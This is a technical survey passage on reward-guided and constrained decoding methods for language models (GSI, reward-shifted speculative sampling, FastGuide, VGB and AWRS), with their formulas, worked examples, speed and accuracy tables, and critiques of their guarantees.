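Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, object that RSD's guarantee allows it to do no better than the draft model. Their own method, GSI, aims for the large model's distribution tilted by the reward, which they rewrite in terms of the draft model:

$$p_{\text{large}}(s)\, e^{\beta r(s)} = p_{\text{draft}}(s)\, e^{\beta \tilde r(s)}, \qquad \tilde r(s) = r(s) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p_{\text{large}}(s)}{p_{\text{draft}}(s)}$$

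The draft model writes n versions of the next reasoning step. The large model computes the probability of each version, which is much faster than writing them, and a process reward model scores them. The program picks one version with probability proportional to exp(βr̃), where r̃ is the version's adjusted reward, and accepts it if r̃ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the program falls back on soft Best-of-n, in which the large model writes n versions and the program picks one in the same way, using the plain reward.

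Geuter and colleagues used a β of 20. At that setting, a step that is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely under the large model than under the small one loses 0.5 points. A reward of 0.9 would then become 0.4, and the program would reject the step. In a 50-token step, the average token's probability has to differ by only about 20% to produce a gap this large, so wording alone can cause a rejection. The paper includes an example in which GSI rejects a correct step for this reason.

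Without the rejection step, GSI approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, and Geuter and colleagues prove a bound. To get within a KL divergence of ε, it is enough that

$$n \ge \frac{(\chi^2 + 1)\, e^{2\beta R} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

where χ² measures how much the large model's distribution differs from the draft's, and R is the maximum reward. With β = 20 and R = 1, the exponential alone is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The experiments used at most 256 samples, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The bound covers the worst case, and GSI may still be close to its target in practice.

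Multiplying the average time per step by the average number of steps gives these times per problem, in seconds:

| Draft and large model, GPU | n | Soft Best-of-n, large model | GSI | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, H100 | 4 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, H100 | 16 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, A100 | 4 | 20.7 | 15.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, A100 | 16 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 |

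GSI is 17% to 28% faster than soft Best-of-n with the large model, but in the last row its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Each model had its own GPU, and GSI needed three GPUs where soft Best-of-n needed two, so an operator who pays by the GPU-hour might save nothing.

RSD was even faster, but its accuracy was lower, about the same as that of soft Best-of-n with the draft model. It accepted 95% to 98% of the draft steps. Its threshold of 0.7 comes from experiments with a single draft per step, and may be too lenient when there are several drafts to choose from.

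### Training the preference into the draft model

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, use no reward model during generation. They fine-tune a small draft model on preferred answers and then train it further with DPO. Under the ordinary acceptance rule, the unaligned target model would reject most of what the draft had learned. In their test with a 125-million-parameter draft and a 6.7-billion-parameter target, the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 8%.

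Their rule compares the target model with the draft as it was before DPO:

$$\min\Bigl(1,\; \frac{p_{\text{target}}(v \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(v \mid x)}\Bigr)$$

The tuned draft proposes the tokens, but its new preferences don't count against them. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. If all goes well, the result is

$$q(v \mid x) \propto p_{\text{target}}(v \mid x)\, \frac{p_{\text{after}}(v \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(v \mid x)}$$

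This is the DExperts formula at β = 1, with the tuned draft as the expert and the untuned draft as the anti-expert. Suppose DPO changes the draft's probabilities for "awful", "great" and "okay" from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The base model's probabilities then change from 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 to 0.22, 0.66 and 0.12.

Those three products happen to add up to 1. In general they don't, and the method then samples from a somewhat different distribution. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the method gives the optimal reward-tilted distribution, but their proof assumes that the tuned draft equals the untuned one multiplied by e to the power of the scaled reward, with no rescaling. They acknowledge that such perfect alignment is hard to achieve or verify.

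The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B with a 0.5B draft model on one L40S GPU. A separate 7B reward model scored the answers.

| Method | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.63 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary speculative decoding | 5.74 | 7.6 |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 6.14 | 10.7 |
| CARDS | 6.41 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 58.0 |

The method is 5.4 times as fast as Best-of-10 and achieves about two thirds of its gain in reward. Best-of-10 took about nine times as long as generating a single answer, so it gained little from batching. A better implementation would narrow the speed gap. In this test, even ordinary speculative decoding was slower than decoding without speculation, although it cut the number of target-model runs from 128 to 59. Running the draft model probably used up the time saved.

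Li, Wu and colleagues report that their method earns higher rewards than Best-of-5 with two older OPT models, but those results come from a single run and look unreliable. Ordinary speculative decoding should leave the average reward unchanged, yet in these tests it lowered the reward from 3.21 to 2.00 with one model and raised it from 3.13 to 3.85 with the other. Their method raised the reward by 0.67 and 0.93 over the same unsteered models, compared with these unexplained changes of 1.21 and 0.72.

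### FastGuide: using one guidance calculation for several tokens

Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in any order. To steer such a model, a program can provisionally fill the remaining positions, score the text with a reward model and compute how changes to each position's logits would affect the reward. It then adds the result, called the guidance, to the logits. Repeating this after every token is slow because each calculation requires a forward and a backward pass through the reward model.

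*FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) calculates the guidance once for a group of up to eight positions where the model is confident. It then fills these positions one at a time and updates the language model's own logits after each, recomputing only a few positions near the latest change. If the most likely token for a position now has a probability below 0.5, FastGuide leaves that position for a later round with new guidance. It always fills the first position, so generation can't stall. The method has no acceptance test based on the reward and only approximates token-by-token guidance.

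Reusing old guidance hardly changed the probabilities at confident positions, but reusing old logits made the text clearly worse. Tokens chosen at the same time may not fit together, and guidance makes this worse. In a test that considered two tokens at a time, the average number of clashing pairs per prompt rose from 1.04 without guidance to 2.47 with it.

On an NVIDIA A5000 GPU, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as recalculating the guidance for every token, and its rewards were at most 0.75 points lower. The table shows results for Dream-7B on RM-Bench prompts. Each method generated four answers per prompt, and the reward is that of the best one. A separate 72B model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

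| Method | Reward | Judge's rating | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 4.41 | 4.06 | 6.3 |
| New guidance for every token | 5.42 | 4.15 | 22.9 |
| FastGuide | 4.70 | 4.04 | 6.2 |

In this test, FastGuide took no longer than generation without guidance, because it also saves time on the language model. In the other tests it took between 0.9 and 1.3 times as long. But the judge rated its answers about the same as the unguided ones for both models and all three benchmarks that Thaker and colleagues tested. The higher reward may therefore reflect the particular reward model's biases more than better answers.

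## Correcting a scorer's errors during sampling

A 500-token answer depends on 500 rounds of scoring, so small errors can add up. Two methods from 2025 correct for this during generation. VGB sometimes erases tokens it has already written. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), which works with yes-or-no constraints, gives each text a weight that offsets the distortion from choosing one token at a time.

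### How small errors add up

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so errors in those probabilities multiply. If a scorer makes one kind of token 2% too likely relative to another at every step, then after 100 tokens, a text made only of the first kind is 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2, times too likely relative to a text made only of the second.

Most texts contain both kinds, so the overall damage is smaller. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) works this out for a base model that writes a, b and c with equal probability. A text is acceptable if it contains no c, so correct steering would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix ending in a by 2%, ordinary steering chooses a 50.5% of the time. Over 100 letters, that adds an average of half an a, while the count normally varies by about 5, and no event's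 probability changes by more than about 4 percentage points. Over 10,000 letters, the maximum change is about 38 points. For an error of ε and a text of H tokens, the distortion grows roughly as ε√H until it approaches its maximum.

Errors can also cancel completely. An error shared by all candidates at a step has no effect, as in the basic steering rule. To see the other case, let W(x) be the weight that the scorer gives prefix x, meaning e to the power of β times the score. Ordinary steering multiplies the base probability of a whole text y by

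$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{W(y_{1:t})}{\sum_v p(v \mid y_{1:t-1})\, W(y_{1:t-1}, v)}$$

If every prefix's weight equals the average weight of its continuations, each step's denominator cancels the previous step's numerator. Only the weight of the finished text remains, divided by a constant, so errors don't grow with length. Training a scorer by regression does not enforce this consistency. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why scorers derived from a language model's own probabilities sometimes guide token selection better than scorers fitted directly to rewards.

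### VGB: a walk that can go backwards

In a second example, the scorer ignores the last token of each prefix. Tokens are 0 or 1, the base model writes both equally often, and correct steering would choose 1 about 73% of the time. Both candidates for the next token always get the same score, so steering has no effect. The score reflects whether that choice was good one step later, so a system that can go back can use it to revise the choice.

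VGB therefore treats generation as a random walk over prefixes. From prefix x, the program either adds a token or erases the last one, with probabilities proportional to these quantities:

$$\text{add } v:\; p(v \mid x)\, W(x, v) \qquad\qquad \text{erase}:\; W(x)$$

When a prefix has a weight of 0.6, the program erases a token half the time if the prefix's continuations also average 0.6, and 75% of the time if they average 0.2.

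This works because the program takes a random walk over texts, in which each prefix is linked to each of its one-token extensions. A link's strength is the base probability of the extended text times that text's weight W. The program follows each link with probability proportional to its strength, so it spends time at each text in proportion to the total strength of that text's links. A finished text has only one link, back to its prefix, so the time spent there is proportional to the text's base probability times its weight. If finished texts have exact rewards, this is the correct steered distribution, and errors in the scores of unfinished texts affect only how long the walk takes. The idea comes from a 1989 algorithm for approximate counting by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum.

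### The guarantee and its price

The main theorem assumes exact rewards for finished texts. For an unfinished text, or prefix, the correct weight is the average of e^{βr} over the base model's continuations. With a yes-or-no constraint, it is the probability that the base model's continuation satisfies the constraint. The scorer's weight must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct weight for every prefix. The walk then gets as close to the correct distribution as desired in about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

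The number of steps grows with the square of the text's length because the program erases tokens as well as adding them. With an accurate scorer, it goes back about half the time, so it needs roughly H² steps to advance H tokens. It may also stop at an unfinished text, and restarting raises the total to about H³, though a version that stays longer at finished texts avoids this. For a 500-token answer, H² is 250,000 steps, compared with 500 for ordinary steering.

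Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a guarantee for scorers that are accurate only on average, without requiring exact final rewards. Sampling then takes about H⁵ steps, and the guarantee is much weaker. For 100-token texts with ε = 1, it allows the texts that make up 90% of the correct distribution to be up to 192,000 times rarer than they should be.

A small absolute error is not enough for either theorem. Suppose only one sequence of 100 zeros and ones is acceptable. Given the correct first half, a base model that chooses each digit at random has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of completing the sequence correctly. A scorer that outputs zero for every prefix up to that point is wrong by less than 10⁻¹⁵, but it provides no guidance. Most of the scorers described so far minimize squared error, which does little to prevent such errors.

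### Experiments with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on balanced sequences of mostly square brackets, then had it complete a prefix of only round ones. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per method, with a scorer trained on 10,000 completions. A step is one move of the walk or, for the best-of methods, one candidate token.

| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
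|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Ordinary steering | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 4 at each token | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB is accurate without losing variety, but it takes 23 times as many steps as ordinary steering. If a program can check finished texts, repeating ordinary steering until a text passes would take about 29 steps on average. The case for VGB therefore depends on getting the right mix of texts as well as correct ones.

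A second test measured this on 12 prefixes, using the true reward for finished texts. On all 12, VGB's distribution of opening bracket positions was closer to the correct one than ordinary steering's, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. VGB took 416 steps on average, while generating complete texts with the base model until one passed took 604 and sampled from exactly the right distribution. This 31% reduction is modest, but it should grow when acceptable texts are rarer than on these prefixes, where the base model succeeded 1% to 10% of the time. The momentum version, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, was much faster but matched the distribution no better than ordinary steering.

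In all these experiments the walk stopped at the first finished text, a shortcut that the theorems don't cover. The tests with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, were also small. When the model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB brought the distribution of lengths closer to the correct one but showed no clear advantage on two other measures.

Later work applies the same principle to other kinds of generators. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026), the sampler masks words again instead of erasing the last one. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to continuous data.

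### Why banning tokens distorts whole texts

Many applications need output that obeys a strict rule, such as that it must be valid JSON, a common data format. The usual method, token masking, checks every token in the vocabulary at each step, removes those that would break the rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This can be very slow when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens.

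Masking also favors openings that are hard to complete properly within the constraint. When Rohatgi and colleagues asked for a sentence without the letter "e", masking produced one about buying "two hamburgars". The opening "hamburg" was allowed, but its normal ending, "ers", contains an "e".

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a small numerical example in which a base model writes two letters and the second must be "a".

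| Text | Base probability | Correct share | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| ba | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 91.7% | 10% |

Masking allows either first letter, so it starts with "a" 90% of the time. After "a", it forces a second letter that the base model would have written only 1% of the time. The correction weights each text by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Multiplying the masked shares by these weights, 0.01 for "aa" and 0.99 for "ba", restores the correct proportions.

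### Checking one token at a time

AWRS gets both the token and an estimate of Z without checking the whole vocabulary:

1. Draw a token from the base model's probabilities and check only that token.
2. If it fails, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. Keep the first token that passes.
3. Continue drawing in the same way until a second token passes. This token serves only to estimate Z.
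4. Compute the estimate

$$\hat Z = \frac{1 - \psi_0}{n + 1}$$

Here ψ₀ is the total base probability of the tokens that failed before the first pass, and n is the number of failures in both rounds. The chosen token has exactly the same distribution as with masking.

In the café example, the base probabilities are 0.55 for "awful", 0.33 for "great" and 0.12 for "okay". If a rule bans "awful", the true Z is 0.45.

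| What happens | Probability | Estimate of Z |
|---|---|---|
| "Awful" fails in the first round | 0.5500 | 0.225 |
| "Awful" fails in the second round | 0.2475 | 0.5 |
| "Awful" never comes up | 0.2025 | 1 |

Each estimate is wrong, but they average 0.45. Unbiased estimates are enough for sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical method that generates several texts in parallel. After every token, the program multiplies each text's weight by its estimate of Z. When the weights become too uneven, it copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. VGB instead repairs a bad text by erasing tokens.

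### Why the number of checks varies

If step 2 didn't remove failed tokens, it would take 1/Z draws on average to get a token that passes, which is 2 draws when Z is 0.5 and 100 when Z is 0.01. The constrained distribution is the base distribution divided by Z on the allowed tokens, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is −log Z. This expected number of draws therefore equals e raised to that divergence.

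Removing failed tokens helps most when a few of them hold most of the probability. The expected number of checks in the first round is

$$1 + \sum_{v \text{ banned}} \frac{p(v)}{p(v) + Z}$$

If Z is 0.01 and a single banned token has the other 0.99, the first round takes about 2 checks. If 9,900 banned tokens share the 0.99 equally, the first round takes about 99 checks, although the KL divergence is the same. In a test on pattern matching, AWRS typically made two or three checks per token. The minimum is two because each of the two rounds must end with a pass. The number of checks rose with the KL divergence, so a base model that already tends to follow the rule is faster to constrain.

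### What a top-k cutoff leaves out

Checking only the k most likely tokens also saves time, but it introduces a bias. With k = 2 in the café example, banning "awful" leaves only "great", which gets a probability of 1 instead of 0.73. Later weighting can't correct this, because the program never generates texts containing "okay". If none of the k tokens is allowed, generation can't continue.

This bias also builds up over a text. If the top 20 tokens cover 95% of the probability at every step, the base model would stay within them throughout a 100-token text only 0.6% of the time. For open-ended writing, excluding unlikely tokens is partly the purpose of the cutoff. But even with a perfect scorer, the steered output then follows the truncated base model instead of the original.

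AWRS avoids the cutoff because it can draw any token that has a nonzero probability. For large vocabularies, VGB draws 32 candidates at random from the base model instead of taking the top 32. This only approximates the full distribution, but it doesn't permanently exclude any token.

### Accuracy and speed

Lipkin and colleagues tested AWRS on five tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. In the table, "redrawing only" stops after the first passing token and computes no weights. "Check at the end" generates ten complete texts and discards those that break the rule. Full AWRS grows five texts in parallel. Each cell gives the score and the seconds per example.

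| Task | Unsteered | Redrawing only | Check at the end | Full AWRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530, 0.79 s | 0.569, 1.07 s | 0.600, 2.76 s | 0.608, 5.33 s |
| JSON documents | 0.683, 2.37 s | 0.781, 3.78 s | 0.845, 6.24 s | 0.903, 10.51 s |
| Inferring an agent's goal | 0.032, 1.07 s | 0.180, 0.77 s | 0.205, 4.55 s | 0.528, 2.62 s |
| Designing molecules | 0.150, 0.52 s | 0.568, 0.58 s | 0.539, 1.96 s | 0.568, 1.52 s |
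| Pattern matching | 0.570, 0.10 s | 0.993, 0.13 s | 0.781, 0.28 s | 0.990, 0.36 s |

The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the results are. Full masking was practical only for pattern matching, where it took 6.91 seconds and scored 0.978. Redrawing was about 50 times as fast there, with no loss of accuracy.

The weights greatly improved results on inferring goals and clearly improved them on JSON. They made no difference for molecules and patterns, where the checker allows a prefix only if a valid ending exists, so there are no dead ends to avoid. For database queries, full AWRS took nearly twice as long as checking at the end and scored only 0.008 higher, which is well within the margin of error.

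In the pattern test, model size mattered less than the constraint. A 1-billion-parameter model with full AWRS scored 0.974, while an unsteered 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.818.

### From strict rules to graded rewards

AWRS can remove a banned token after one check because the token stays banned. A toxicity score usually makes a token less likely without ruling it out. The program could still draw one token at a time and apply CARDS's acceptance rule, with the required reward τ set to the highest possible reward. But a rejected token might be accepted on the next draw, so the program can't remove it, and the formula for Ẑ no longer holds. Lipkin and colleagues give a simpler estimate for redrawing without removal, which still works. After the first acceptance, the program keeps drawing until it has accepted L more tokens, then estimates Z as L/(n + L), where n is the total number of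 rejections.

Speed then depends on β. In the café example with β = 2 and τ = 1, the program would need about 2.5 draws to choose a token. At β = 100, a typical strength for RAD, it would need about 22,000 draws if every candidate had a reward of 0.9, so scoring 20 candidates directly would be far faster.

VGB can use graded rewards without changing the walk, but strong steering magnifies the scorer's errors. At β = 100, a scoring error of 0.02 changes the weight by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The bound on the number of steps contains the fourth power of that factor, which is about 3,000. RAD's typical error on held-out comments was 0.12, although some of that is noise in the labels. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB only with yes-or-no rewards, so its speed on a task like detoxification is unknown.

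Growing texts in parallel looks more practical. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that sequential Monte Carlo can also tolerate an imperfect scorer, including with graded rewards. It takes time proportional to H if all the texts run at once, compared with at least H² for VGB. But the guarantee is loose. For 100-token texts, if correct steering at most doubles any token's probability, the guarantee requires two million parallel texts to keep the error below 0.1, even with a perfect scorer.

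32 texts were enough to beat Best-of-32 on most MATH-500 problems. But sampling closer to the intended distribution evidently did not mean solving more of them, since more accurate scorers did not lead to more correct answers, and larger scoring errors often went with higher answer accuracy.

None of these corrections can fix a bad reward for finished texts. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a question that the base model answered correctly by majority vote over several samples, but answered incorrectly when guided by a misaligned scorer.
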